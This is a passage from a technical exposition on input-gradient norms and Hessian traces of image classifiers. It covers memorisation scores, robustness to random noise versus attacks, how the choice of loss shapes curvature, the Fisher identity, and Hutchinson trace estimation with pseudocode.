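Researchers who want the amount of curvature regardless of sign therefore often use tr(H²), the square of the Frobenius norm, which is 5,000 in this example. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, chose it over the trace for this reason. They averaged it over training to find images that a network had memorised. When they gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly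 labelled one 97.4% of the time. With 10% wrong labels, the figure was 92.9%. This is good evidence that the score picks out memorised images, but the experiment didn't test robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also penalise tr(H²), because they want all the eigenvalues to be small in magnitude. A penalty on tr(H) could be lowered by making eigenvalues large and negative. Bishop had already raised this objection to the second-derivative part of the noise formula, which has no lower bound.

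A published curvature score may be either tr H or tr(H²), and readers can't tell which from the name. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) introduces tr H as the quantity of interest, but its score estimates tr(H²) up to a constant. The difference matters when comparing networks, because doubling H doubles tr H but quadruples tr(H²). Garg and colleagues also drop the constant, so their scores can rank images within one set-up but have no absolute scale.

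Traces can cancel across images too. If half the test images have a trace of 100 and half have −100, the mean is zero. A report of the mean should therefore include the spread of the individual traces.

### The probability that a prediction survives noise

A user who expects noisy inputs may care less about the average loss than about how often the prediction changes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define average-case robustness as the probability that the classifier still predicts the same class after noise:

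p = P[predicted class at x+δ = predicted class at x].

Adversarial robustness is a yes-or-no property of an input and a maximum perturbation size. An input fails whether the classifier makes errors in 1% of its neighbourhood or 99%, whereas average-case robustness distinguishes these two cases.

The direct way to estimate p is to classify many noisy copies of an image and count the resulting labels. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Their analytical estimators replace most of this sampling with a calculation based on the logit margin.

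For a linear classifier with two classes, Gaussian noise turns the margin m into a normal variable with mean m(x) and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖₂. The prediction survives if the margin stays positive, so

p = Φ( m(x) / (σ‖∇m‖₂) ).

The quantity in brackets is the distance to the boundary in units of σ. At the logistic point the distance is 0.20, so for σ = 0.1 the probability is Φ(2) = 0.977. The Hessian trace of the loss is 4.92 at this point, but it doesn't appear in the formula.

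With more than two classes, the prediction stays the same only if the margin over every rival class stays positive. The same noise can push the input across several boundaries at once, so adding up the separate failure probabilities would count those cases more than once. Han and colleagues instead use a multivariate normal distribution to compute the joint probability that all K − 1 margins stay positive. The correlation between two margins is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If two rival classes each have a boundary at distance 2σ, the prediction stays the same with probability 0.977 when the gradients point the same way and 0.955 when they are perpendicular. The joint probability has no simple formula in general, but estimating it requires sampling in only K − 1 dimensions instead of d.

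Two estimators approximate a neural network's margins as linear functions of the input. The Taylor estimator uses each margin and its gradient at x, so it relies on the same ratio as the first-order distance estimate in the previous section. The MMSE (minimum mean-squared error) estimator averages the margins and their gradients over a few noisy copies of the input (five were enough), which gives a better linear fit across the whole noisy region.

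The trace also helps explain how the error bounds for the two estimators differ. Both bounds hold in the limit of many input dimensions, for margins that are quadratic functions of x whose curvature matrices have no negative eigenvalues. The bound for the Taylor estimator grows with the top eigenvalue of each margin's curvature matrix, divided by the length of the margin's gradient. The MMSE bound uses the same ratio but first subtracts the mean eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by d, from the top one. Averaging over noise already includes the mean effect of curvature, so the remaining error comes only from differences in curvature between directions.

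On a CIFAR-10 residual network, the MMSE estimator agreed best with the counts from 10,000 copies, followed closely by the Taylor estimator. Both became less accurate as σ grew. For 50 images at σ = 0.1, counting took almost 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while the MMSE estimator took six seconds and the Taylor estimator took two. The network's softmax probability was a poor substitute because it doesn't depend on σ.

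### Random distances and worst-case distances

The distance to the boundary also links random noise to attacks. Suppose a linear boundary is at distance D from x. Along a line at angle θ to the shortest path, the distance to the boundary is D/|cos θ|. For a random direction in d dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, so the distance is about √d·D. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3072) at distance 0.2 from the boundary, a random perturbation typically needs a length of about 11 to reach it.

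*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) generalises this to an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m)·D. When m is 1% of d, this is about 10D, only ten times the length an unrestricted attacker needs.

Their theorem covers curved boundaries only if they are nearly flat. To define a boundary's curvature κ, they fit the largest possible ball against each boundary point, on either side, and take the inverse of the smallest radius. The theorem holds if κD is at most 0.2m/d, divided by a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and the desired confidence. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, every ball must have a radius of more than 15,000 times D. Because κ is hard to estimate in many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues didn't check this directly but plotted two-dimensional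 slices of the boundary, which were almost flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. tr H can't be used to check the condition either, because κ describes the decision boundary rather than the loss.

The predicted distances still fitted well. In four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the large photograph collection ImageNet, the average distance within random subspaces was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction for m between d/100 and d. These measurements didn't include single random directions.

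Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested fully random noise on VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. They found the noise level at which 1.5% of noisy copies changed class. A formula with the √d factor and a constant fitted to a linear digit classifier closely predicted this level for several shapes of noise. The formula also predicted that rounding pixel values, which acts much like uniform noise, would do little harm, and most images kept their class with only 3 bits.

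The factor of √d doesn't always hold. For uniform noise with a limited max norm, the factor is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the weight vector of a linear classifier or the margin's gradient at the nearest boundary point. This is close to √d if the entries of w have similar sizes, but 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel. The factor can also differ from √d when the noise is confined to some of the pixels. When Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels, the ratio was mostly between ½√d and 2√d, but it could exceed that range for images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise doesn't meet the boundary at a typical angle.

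The distance to the boundary can also be calculated from the error rate. For a linear classifier, an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 means that the boundary is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives this example and notes that the noise itself has length 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times the distance to the boundary. In its experiments, most test points were close to this linear prediction.

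A low error rate under noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is safe from attacks. If the boundary is at distance 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error in about three of every ten million draws. A test with 10,000 noisy copies would almost certainly produce no errors, yet an attacker could cause one with a perturbation less than a tenth as long as the noise.

### Sensor noise and adversaries

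If sensor noise or other random corruption is small, averages to zero and is independent across pixels with a known variance σ², the expected rise in loss is tr H multiplied by σ²/2. The formula doesn't apply to a blur or a change in brightness, because these move the pixels in a systematic direction and the gradient term no longer averages out. Average-case robustness is the better measure of how often the prediction changes.

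The trace only loosely limits the curvature an adversary can exploit. The top eigenvalue is at least tr H/d and, if no eigenvalue is negative, at most tr H. Under that condition, a trace of 100 on CIFAR-10 allows a top eigenvalue anywhere from 0.033 to 100. The trace also leaves out the gradient, so a loss that is linear in the input has a trace of zero however steep it is.

Networks can rank differently under noise and under attack. Demyanov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with several methods and tested them under both. Adversarial training produced the network most robust to the fast gradient sign attack, but the network with ordinary training was the most robust to Gaussian noise. The networks were small, and the researchers had tuned each method for accuracy on clean images rather than for robustness, so the ranking might change with other settings.

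## How the loss function enters both quantities

The gradient norm and the Hessian trace are both computed from derivatives of a loss, so switching to another loss changes their values even if the network and its decisions stay the same. The chain rule separates the loss's contribution from the network's.

### The chain-rule split

Let z(x) be the vector of K logits, and let ℓ(z) be the loss as a function of the logits for a fixed label, so that L(x) = ℓ(z(x)). The Jacobian J is the K × d matrix whose k-th row is ∇z_k, the gradient of the k-th logit with respect to the input. The chain rule gives

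g = Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂z_k) ∇z_k = Jᵀ∇ℓ.

Both factors in the sum depend on x, so differentiating again produces two terms:

H = JᵀCJ + Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂z_k) ∇²z_k.

Here C is the K × K matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The first term, the Gauss–Newton term, uses the Jacobian of the logits to convert this curvature into curvature with respect to the input. The second term sums the Hessians of the logits with respect to the input, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this decomposition for any composition of two functions and notes that the first term is the whole Hessian when the inner function is linear.

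In the logistic example, the score is linear, so the second term is zero. Suppose we replace the score with s = 1 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2(x₁² + x₂²), which has the same value and gradient at x = (0, 0). The trace of ∇²s is −8 and the slope of the loss in s is −0.269, so the second term adds 2.15 and tr H rises from 4.92 to 7.07. If the true label were −1, the slope would be 0.731 and tr H would be −0.93.

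In a piecewise-linear network, the logits are linear within each region of input space, so ∇²z_k is zero except on the borders between regions. Almost no input lies exactly on a border, so all the curvature at a typical point comes from the loss. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, follow this curvature backwards layer by layer. A ReLU layer adds no curvature of its own. If A is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the output of a ReLU layer with weights W, the matrix with respect to the layer's input is WᵀDADW, where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. They also conclude that sharpness is always greatest at the last layer. This doesn't carry over to the input Hessian, because multiplying by W can increase the curvature. In the logistic example, the curvature with respect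 to the score is 0.197, but the Hessian trace with respect to the input is 4.92.

ReLU units alone don't make a network piecewise-linear. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, show that the second term is certain to vanish only if every operation is affine (linear plus a constant) within the region. Batch normalisation meets this condition at test time, when it uses stored statistics. Layer normalisation doesn't, because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. Attention layers don't either, because they multiply activations together. A transformer with ReLU units therefore generally has both terms.

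The weight Hessian splits in the same way, but its second term does not vanish even in ReLU networks. For example, the second derivative of the product abx from the first section with respect to a and b is x. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) warns against the common practice of dropping this term. In the input Hessian of a ReLU network, the second term is zero, and *Beyond Folklore* (2019) stresses that the Gauss–Newton form is therefore exact.

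As in the ReLU example of the previous section, derivatives at a point do not capture the kinks. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) points out that, as a result, the loss with ReLU and cross-entropy is not a convex function of the input, even though at almost every input H has no negative eigenvalues.

### Cross-entropy

In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is ℓ = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The input gradient is therefore

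g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇z_k = μ − ∇z_y, with μ = Σ_k p_k∇z_k.

The vector μ is the mean of the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Differentiating p_j with respect to z_k gives p_j(1 − p_j) if j = k and −p_jp_k otherwise, so

C = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. In a piecewise-linear network, H = JᵀCJ. Multiplying this out gives

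H = Σ_k p_k ∇z_k∇z_kᵀ − μμᵀ and tr H = Σ_k p_k‖∇z_k − μ‖₂².

If we draw a class at random according to the predicted probabilities, H is the covariance matrix of that class's logit gradient, and tr H is that gradient's total variance. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the formula for H in ReLU networks, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as a variance.

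Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and logit gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probability-weighted mean gradient μ is (1.4, 0.1), and the squared distances of the three gradients from μ are 0.37, 2.77 and 3.17. The average of these distances, weighted by the same probabilities, is tr H = 1.13.

The same trace can be written as a sum over pairs of classes, Σ p_jp_k‖∇z_j − ∇z_k‖₂², where ∇z_j − ∇z_k is the gradient of the margin between classes j and k. A pair contributes little if either class has a very low probability, even if the margin between them is steep. With two classes there is only one pair, and the formula reduces to p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², which equals 4.92 at the logistic point.

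H has no negative eigenvalues because a variance can't be negative, so the cancellation described in the previous section can't occur in a piecewise-linear network with cross-entropy. The entries in each row of C add up to zero, so H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, or nine out of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

The label doesn't appear in C, so in a piecewise-linear network, changing the label changes g but not H. For example, label smoothing with a target of 0.9 instead of 1 at the logistic point lowers the gradient norm from 1.34 to 0.84 but leaves the trace at 4.92. More seriously, the trace is close to zero for a confident prediction whether it is right or wrong. The gradient distinguishes the two cases, because it approaches zero when the prediction is right and the full margin gradient when it is wrong. When Walter and colleagues attacked networks, the altered images often ended up in flat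 regions where the network was confidently wrong. They measured flatness in the weights of the last layer, but their measure contains the trace of C as a factor.

In a smooth network, high confidence doesn't justify ignoring the second term of H, because both terms can shrink at the same rate as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. Let ε = 1 − p_y be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong classes. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) shows, in a proof about weight derivatives, that the trace of C is at most 2ε and that the absolute slopes |p_k − y_k| add up to 2ε. These results involve only the loss, so they also apply to input derivatives.

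### Squared loss and hinge loss

The table gives the first and second derivatives of each loss with respect to the logits. Substituting them into the chain-rule decomposition gives g and H. Here S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and in the hinge loss, y is the true class and j is the highest-scoring other class.

| Loss | Slope, ∇ℓ | Curvature, C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_y | p − y | S |
| Squared, on raw scores, ½‖z − y‖₂² | z − y | identity matrix |
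| Squared, on softmax outputs, ½‖p − y‖₂² | S(p − y) | S² + Σ_k (p_k − y_k)∇²p_k |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z_y + z_j) | −1 for y and 1 for j, or 0 beyond the margin | 0, except at kinks |

With squared loss on raw scores, the trace in a piecewise-linear network is ‖J‖_F², the sum of all squared logit derivatives. It doesn't depend on the label or the network's confidence. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) contrasts this constant curvature with that of cross-entropy. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that no eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ exceeds ½, so for the same J, the cross-entropy trace is at most half of ‖J‖_F².

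Zhang and colleagues bound the top eigenvalue of H by 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k)‖J‖₂², where ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Their main text omits the factor of 2, but it is necessary because with two equally probable classes, p(1 − p) is ¼ while C has an eigenvalue of ½.

The factor ½ in the squared loss is a convention, and omitting it doubles both g and tr H. *Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (2019) omits it, so the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs is twice the identity matrix. Averaging the squared errors over the K outputs instead of summing them divides both g and tr H by K.

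Applying squared loss to softmax outputs gives quite different results. Demyanov and colleagues note that p − y is the derivative of squared loss with respect to the probabilities, but the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits. The derivative of squared loss with respect to the logits therefore has an extra factor of S, which is close to zero whenever the network is confident.

With two classes and a single output p for the correct class, the loss is ½(1 − p)². Its slope in the score is −p(1 − p)² and its curvature is p(1 − p)²(3p − 1). At the logistic point, these give a gradient norm of 0.26 and a trace of 1.58. The curvature is negative when p is below ⅓, so the trace can be negative even in a ReLU network. The slope also approaches zero as the network becomes confidently wrong. At p = 0.01, it is about 0.01 in absolute value, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy.

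*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) gives a two-class example of how this lack of convexity can produce an extra minimum. With a target probability of 0.5, the squared loss has a single stationary point, at a score of zero. Adding a small quadratic penalty centred on a score of 5.5 produces two minima, at about 0.98 and 5.24, whereas a convex loss with the same penalty would have only one.

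Hinge loss is piecewise linear in the logits, so in a piecewise-linear network its Hessian with respect to the input is zero at almost every input. Its input gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y when the logit of the true class y exceeds that of the highest-scoring other class j by less than 1, and zero when the margin is larger.

### The Fisher identity

For cross-entropy, if we average over labels drawn from the model's own prediction, where class k has probability p_k, the average Hessian equals the average of ggᵀ, the matrix with entries g_ig_j, where g is the gradient. This average is the Fisher information matrix F.

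To prove it, let L_k = −log p_k be the loss when the label is k, with gradient g_k and Hessian H_k. Then g_k = −∇p_k/p_k, and differentiating again gives

H_k = g_kg_kᵀ − ∇²p_k/p_k.

Multiplying by p_k and adding over the classes gives

Σ_k p_kH_k = Σ_k p_kg_kg_kᵀ − ∇²(Σ_k p_k).

The probabilities add up to 1 at every x, so the last term is zero. The trace of ggᵀ is ‖g‖₂², and therefore

Σ_k p_k tr H_k = Σ_k p_k‖g_k‖₂².

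Zhang and colleagues prove the matrix form with the same steps. The proof doesn't require a piecewise-linear network, only probabilities with second derivatives.

In the three-class example, the squared distances from μ are also the squared gradient norms for the three possible labels, so their probability-weighted average is the trace. The curved score has traces of 7.07 and −0.93 for its two labels, which have probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The weighted average of the traces is 4.92, the same as that of the squared gradient norms, 1.81 and 13.36. The score's curvature cancels in this average because the slopes p_k − y_k average to zero over the labels. F therefore equals the Gauss–Newton term, JᵀCJ, in any softmax network.

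The same matrix, F, describes how the whole predicted distribution changes with the input. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, is about ½δ·Fδ between the predictions at x and x + δ when δ is small. There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) uses the eigenvalues of F to find the directions in which a network is most sensitive. Zhang and colleagues derive a robustness score from the largest eigenvalue, and *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses F in training.

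Under Gaussian noise with variance σ², the average divergence is about (σ²/2) tr F, by the same calculation as in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues write this formula with the top eigenvalue in place of the trace, which is correct only if F has a single nonzero eigenvalue.

They also tested the quadratic approximation on 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The error was between 0.00003 and 0.0017 for four adversarially trained networks. They compared this error with the top eigenvalue of F, not with the divergence itself, so the relative error is unclear.

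### Why one true label is not enough

For a single label, nothing cancels the leftover term −∇²p_y/p_y, so at the logistic point the squared gradient norm for the true label is well below the trace. The wrong label has a probability of only 0.269 but contributes almost three quarters of the average squared gradient norm.

We can work out the gap exactly for a piecewise-linear network. The variance of the logit gradients has a part between the true class and the mean of its rivals and a part among the rivals, which gives

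tr H = ‖g‖₂² p_y/(1 − p_y) + (1 − p_y)V,

where V is the variance of the rivals' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. With two classes there is only one rival, so V is zero and the trace is ‖g‖₂² multiplied by the odds p_y/(1 − p_y). For a correct prediction with a probability of 0.99, the trace is 99 times the squared gradient norm.

Singla and colleagues derive a simpler approximation, H ≈ ggᵀ/(1 − p_y), for classifiers with many classes and high confidence, assuming that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The approximation implies that the curvature adds almost no new direction to the gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that including H barely changed which pixels appeared important when the network was confident, but clearly changed them when it was not.

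This approximation can be off by a factor of about two for the trace. It keeps only the top eigenvalue of C, which is 1,000ε for 1,000 classes if each wrong class has probability ε. The other 998 nonzero eigenvalues are all about ε. Ignoring them is reasonable when the direction matters, because their Frobenius norm is only 3% of the top eigenvalue. But they add up to 998ε, nearly as much as the top eigenvalue, so tr H is about twice ‖g‖₂²/(1 − p_y) if the logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long.

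Demyanov and colleagues give an example where the trace equals the squared gradient norm for each label. They use one neuron whose output p = w·x + b is itself the probability, with the loss −log p for label 1 and −log(1 − p) for label 0. For label 1, the gradient is −w/p and the Hessian is wwᵀ/p², so the trace and the squared gradient norm are both ‖w‖₂²/p². They are equal because p is linear in x, so the leftover term is zero.

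But a linear output falls outside the range from 0 to 1 for many inputs, so classifiers use a sigmoid or softmax. With the sigmoid, the leftover term returns and the identity no longer holds. Demyanov and colleagues state the condition in their derivation but omit it when they first present the result, so a reader could easily apply the identity to ordinary logistic regression. At the logistic point, doing so would give a trace of 1.81 instead of 4.92.

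On a test set, the average squared gradient norm and the average trace should match if the labels occur with the predicted probabilities. They can differ when the network is overconfident, because images that it confidently misclassifies have large gradients and small traces, which can raise the average squared gradient norm above the average trace.

### One classifier under four losses

The logistic example shows how much the choice of loss matters. The score is 1, the true label is +1 and w has length 5, so for any loss ℓ(s), the gradient norm is 5|ℓ′(s)| and the trace is 25ℓ″(s). The rows of this table differ only in the loss.

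| Loss | ‖g‖₂ | tr H | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−s)) | 1.34 | 4.92 | 0.20 |
| Exponential, e^(−s) | 1.84 | 9.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared with target 1, ½(s − 1)² | 0 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − s), just beyond its margin | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Squared loss gives the lowest possible gradient norm and the highest trace of the four. It also penalises scores above its target. If we move the point so that its score is 3, the input becomes safer because its distance to the boundary triples to 0.60, but the squared-loss gradient norm rises from 0 to 10.

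Hinge loss has a kink at a score of 1, so the table uses a point just beyond it. At a score of 0.99, the gradient norm is 5, although the distance to the boundary has hardly changed. The trace is zero on both sides of the kink, so the noise formula predicts no average rise in loss. But noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average hinge loss by about 0.20, because about half of the draws cross the kink.

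### Comparing models trained with different losses

If each model's gradient norm is computed from its own training loss, a difference between two models' norms may reflect only their different losses. Evaluating all the models with one common function and reporting the training loss separately solves this problem.

The logit margin is the best choice for comparing gradients because its definition involves no loss. Dividing the margin by its gradient norm gives the first-order distance estimate from the second section. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that the margin, unlike cross-entropy, relates directly to the decision, but that multiplying the logits by a constant changes both the margin and cross-entropy. The constant cancels in the ratio of the margin to its gradient norm, so this ratio is safer to compare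 than either quantity alone.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses logit margins to compare networks trained with different losses. It assumes that each logit has a Lipschitz constant, so a large enough margin guarantees that small input changes won't alter the prediction. Networks trained with methods that gave more weight to difficult examples had smaller margins than those trained with ordinary adversarial training. A smaller margin indicates lower robustness only if the networks' Lipschitz constants are similar, which is another reason to divide the margin by the gradient norm.

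Cross-entropy is a less neutral measure, even if we apply it to every model. Squared loss on raw scores trains the true class's logit towards 1 and the others towards 0. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports that networks trained this way on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images were severely underconfident after softmax converted their scores into probabilities. This follows from the targets, since with ten classes a perfect fit gives the true class a probability of only 0.23. Multiplying the logits by 6.8 would leave the network's decisions unchanged, but it would raise that probability to 0.99 and make the cross-entropy gradient about 11 times smaller.

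The margin can't replace the loss for comparing traces, because in a piecewise-linear network the margin is also piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero at almost every input. Comparing traces requires a shared loss with curvature, such as cross-entropy with unsmoothed labels. Because C depends on the predicted probabilities, the comparison should report their distribution for each model. If two models have similar probabilities, a difference in their traces is more likely to come from the logit gradients.

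## Computing both quantities on a trained network

One backward pass gives the input gradient, just as it gives the weight gradients during training. The trace takes more work. For most images, H is too large to compute and store in full, so the usual method estimates its trace from products of H with random vectors.

### The procedure

The network has to be in evaluation mode before any derivatives are computed. This mode switches off dropout (the random deletion of units during training) and makes batch normalisation use its stored statistics. In training mode, batch normalisation computes its statistics from the current batch, so each image's loss also depends on the pixels of the other images. If the image is divided by each channel's standard deviation, that division belongs inside the differentiated function, so that x stays on the 0–1 pixel scale. The loss function is also a choice,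 and here it is cross-entropy with the true label.

```
put the network in evaluation mode
x = batch of images, pixel values from 0 to 1
L = sum over images of loss(network(normalise(x)), y)
g = gradient of L with respect to x
gradient norm of each image = norm of its part of g

repeat n times:
    v  = random +1 or -1 for every entry of x
    Hv = gradient of (g · v) with respect to x
    for each image, record t = v · Hv and q = ‖Hv‖²

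trace          = mean of t
standard error = standard deviation of t / √n
trace of H²    = mean of q
```

The code sums the losses so that a single backward pass returns a separate gradient for every image. This works because each image's pixels affect only one term of the sum. Averaging over a batch of 128 instead would divide every gradient and every trace by 128.

### Hessian-vector products

For a fixed v, the product g·v is a single number, and its derivative with respect to x_i is Σ_j H_ij v_j, which is the i-th entry of Hv. Differentiating twice therefore gives Hv without forming H. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) gives a short implementation and notes that its running time, as a multiple of the function's own, doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Computing the full Hessian takes about d gradient computations, according to *Hessian of Perplexity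 for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025). That is about 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The pseudocode twice applies reverse-mode differentiation, which works backwards from the output. Forward mode instead carries one chosen direction from the input to the output. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* lists all four combinations of the two modes. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) explains that applying forward mode to the gradient often needs the least memory because the software doesn't have to store the intermediate results of the first backward pass. *Rod Flow* (2026) estimates that this version takes roughly as much computation as two gradients.

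The other method takes the difference between two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h.

It needs only ordinary gradients, but the result depends on the step h.

A ReLU unit has no second derivative at its kink. Software returns zero there, which Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress is a computational convention. Differentiating a piecewise-linear network twice therefore returns only the Gauss–Newton term JᵀCJ, however many kinks lie close to the image.

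### The Hutchinson estimator

The Hutchinson estimator of tr H averages v·Hv over random vectors v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is unbiased because v·Hv = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij v_i v_j, and the mean of v_i v_j is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The mean of v·Hv is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is tr H.

The variance depends on the distribution of v. For Gaussian entries, we can express v in the eigenvectors of H, where its coordinates c_i are again independent standard normal variables. Then v·Hv = Σ λ_i c_i², and since each c_i² has variance 2, the variance is

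2 Σ λ_i² = 2‖H‖_F².

If the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, v_i² is always 1, so the diagonal of H contributes no error at all. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) writes the error as 2 Σ_{i<j} H_ij v_i v_j. The products v_i v_j are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the variance is

4 Σ_{i<j} H_ij² = 2(‖H‖_F² − Σ_i H_ii²).

This is never larger than the Gaussian variance, and it is zero for a diagonal matrix.

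At the logistic point of the first section, H has the rows (1.77, 2.36) and (2.36, 3.15). For v = (1, 1), v·Hv is the sum of all four entries, 9.63. For v = (1, −1), it is 1.77 + 3.15 − 2 × 2.36 = 0.20. The other two sign vectors give the same two values. The mean is 4.92, which is the correct trace, but no single sign vector gives a value close to it. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 4.72, compared with 6.95 for Gaussian vectors.

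### How many random vectors a given precision needs

With n vectors, the standard error is the standard deviation of v·Hv divided by √n. For Gaussian vectors, a relative standard error of ε therefore requires

n = 2‖H‖_F² / (ε tr H)².

| Nonzero eigenvalues | ‖H‖_F / tr H | Vectors for 10% | Vectors for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| nine, all equal | 0.33 | 23 | 2,223 |
| 3,072, all equal | 0.018 | 1 | 7 |
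| 50 and −50 | undefined | no number suffices | no number suffices |

*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) describes the same pattern: the relative error is smallest when many eigenvalues contribute to the trace. Image classifiers are an unfavourable case. For a piecewise-linear CIFAR-10 network with cross-entropy loss, the input Hessian has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, all positive, so estimating the trace with a standard error of 10% takes between 23 and 200 Gaussian vectors. Using random signs instead of Gaussian entries helps little when the curvature is spread over many pixels, because the diagonal entries then account for only a small part of ‖H‖_F².

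Guaranteed error bounds require far more vectors. *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) quotes 20 ε⁻² log(2/δ) Gaussian vectors for a relative error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, which is about 7,400 vectors for an error of 10% with 95% probability. This bound is very conservative, since even in the worst row with a positive trace, two standard errors come to 10% with 800 vectors.

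When the Hessian H has eigenvalues of both signs, its trace can be close to zero, so the estimation error should not be measured relative to the trace. *Dynamic Trace Estimation* (2021) measures it relative to ‖H‖_F instead, and states that no known method for general matrices reaches an error of ε‖H‖_F with fewer than the order of 1/ε² matrix-vector products. For example, if the only nonzero eigenvalues are 50 and −50, the trace is zero, and an estimate from 100 Gaussian vectors has a standard error of 10.

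The pseudocode computes the standard error from the spread of the estimates, as *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) recommends. This standard error is unreliable when n is very small. At the logistic point, two random sign vectors give the same value half the time, and the calculated standard error is then zero even though the estimate is off by 4.72.

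A mean over a test set needs far fewer vectors per image, because the errors in the estimates for different images average out. Suppose the Hessian for each of 1,000 images has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 5. One Gaussian vector per image gives the mean trace with a standard error of 0.22, or 4.5%. Estimating the trace accurately for every image takes much more compute, because 200 Hessian-vector products take about as long as 400 gradients. A 20-step PGD attack needs only 20 gradients.

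Newer estimators need fewer products with H when a few eigenvalues dominate. Hutch++ multiplies H by several random vectors to find the directions in which it acts most strongly, computes the trace exactly within those directions and estimates only the remainder. If H has nine nonzero eigenvalues, nine Gaussian vectors are almost certain to find all the directions, so 18 products give the exact trace. XTrace, a refinement, uses each random vector in both steps. In the tests in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra*, such methods helped little when the eigenvalues fell off slowly but a lot when they fell off fast.

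### The exact trace of a piecewise-linear network

For a piecewise-linear network with K classes, K backward passes, one for each logit, give all the rows of J. The variance formula of the previous section then gives the trace exactly. With ten classes this takes ten backward passes, so there is no reason to estimate the trace. The exact value is also useful for testing an estimator's code, since its estimates from double differentiation should converge to that value.

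The same K passes also give the eigenvalues of H. Singla and colleagues factor C as BBᵀ, so H = (JᵀB)(JᵀB)ᵀ. H has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the K × K matrix BᵀJJᵀB, which is small enough to decompose directly. One suitable factor is B = diag(√p) − p(√p)ᵀ, where √p is the vector of square roots of the probabilities. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with 1,000 ImageNet classes, their calculation took about 4.2 seconds per image on one graphics card.

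With 1,000 classes, the random estimate can take less computation. For the confident predictions described in the previous section, the top eigenvalue is about half the trace, so ‖H‖_F / tr H is about 0.5. Fifty random vectors, which take about as much computation as 100 gradients, then give a standard error of 10% of the trace.

In a network that is not piecewise linear, this method returns only the Gauss–Newton part of the trace.

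### The largest eigenvalues and the trace of H squared

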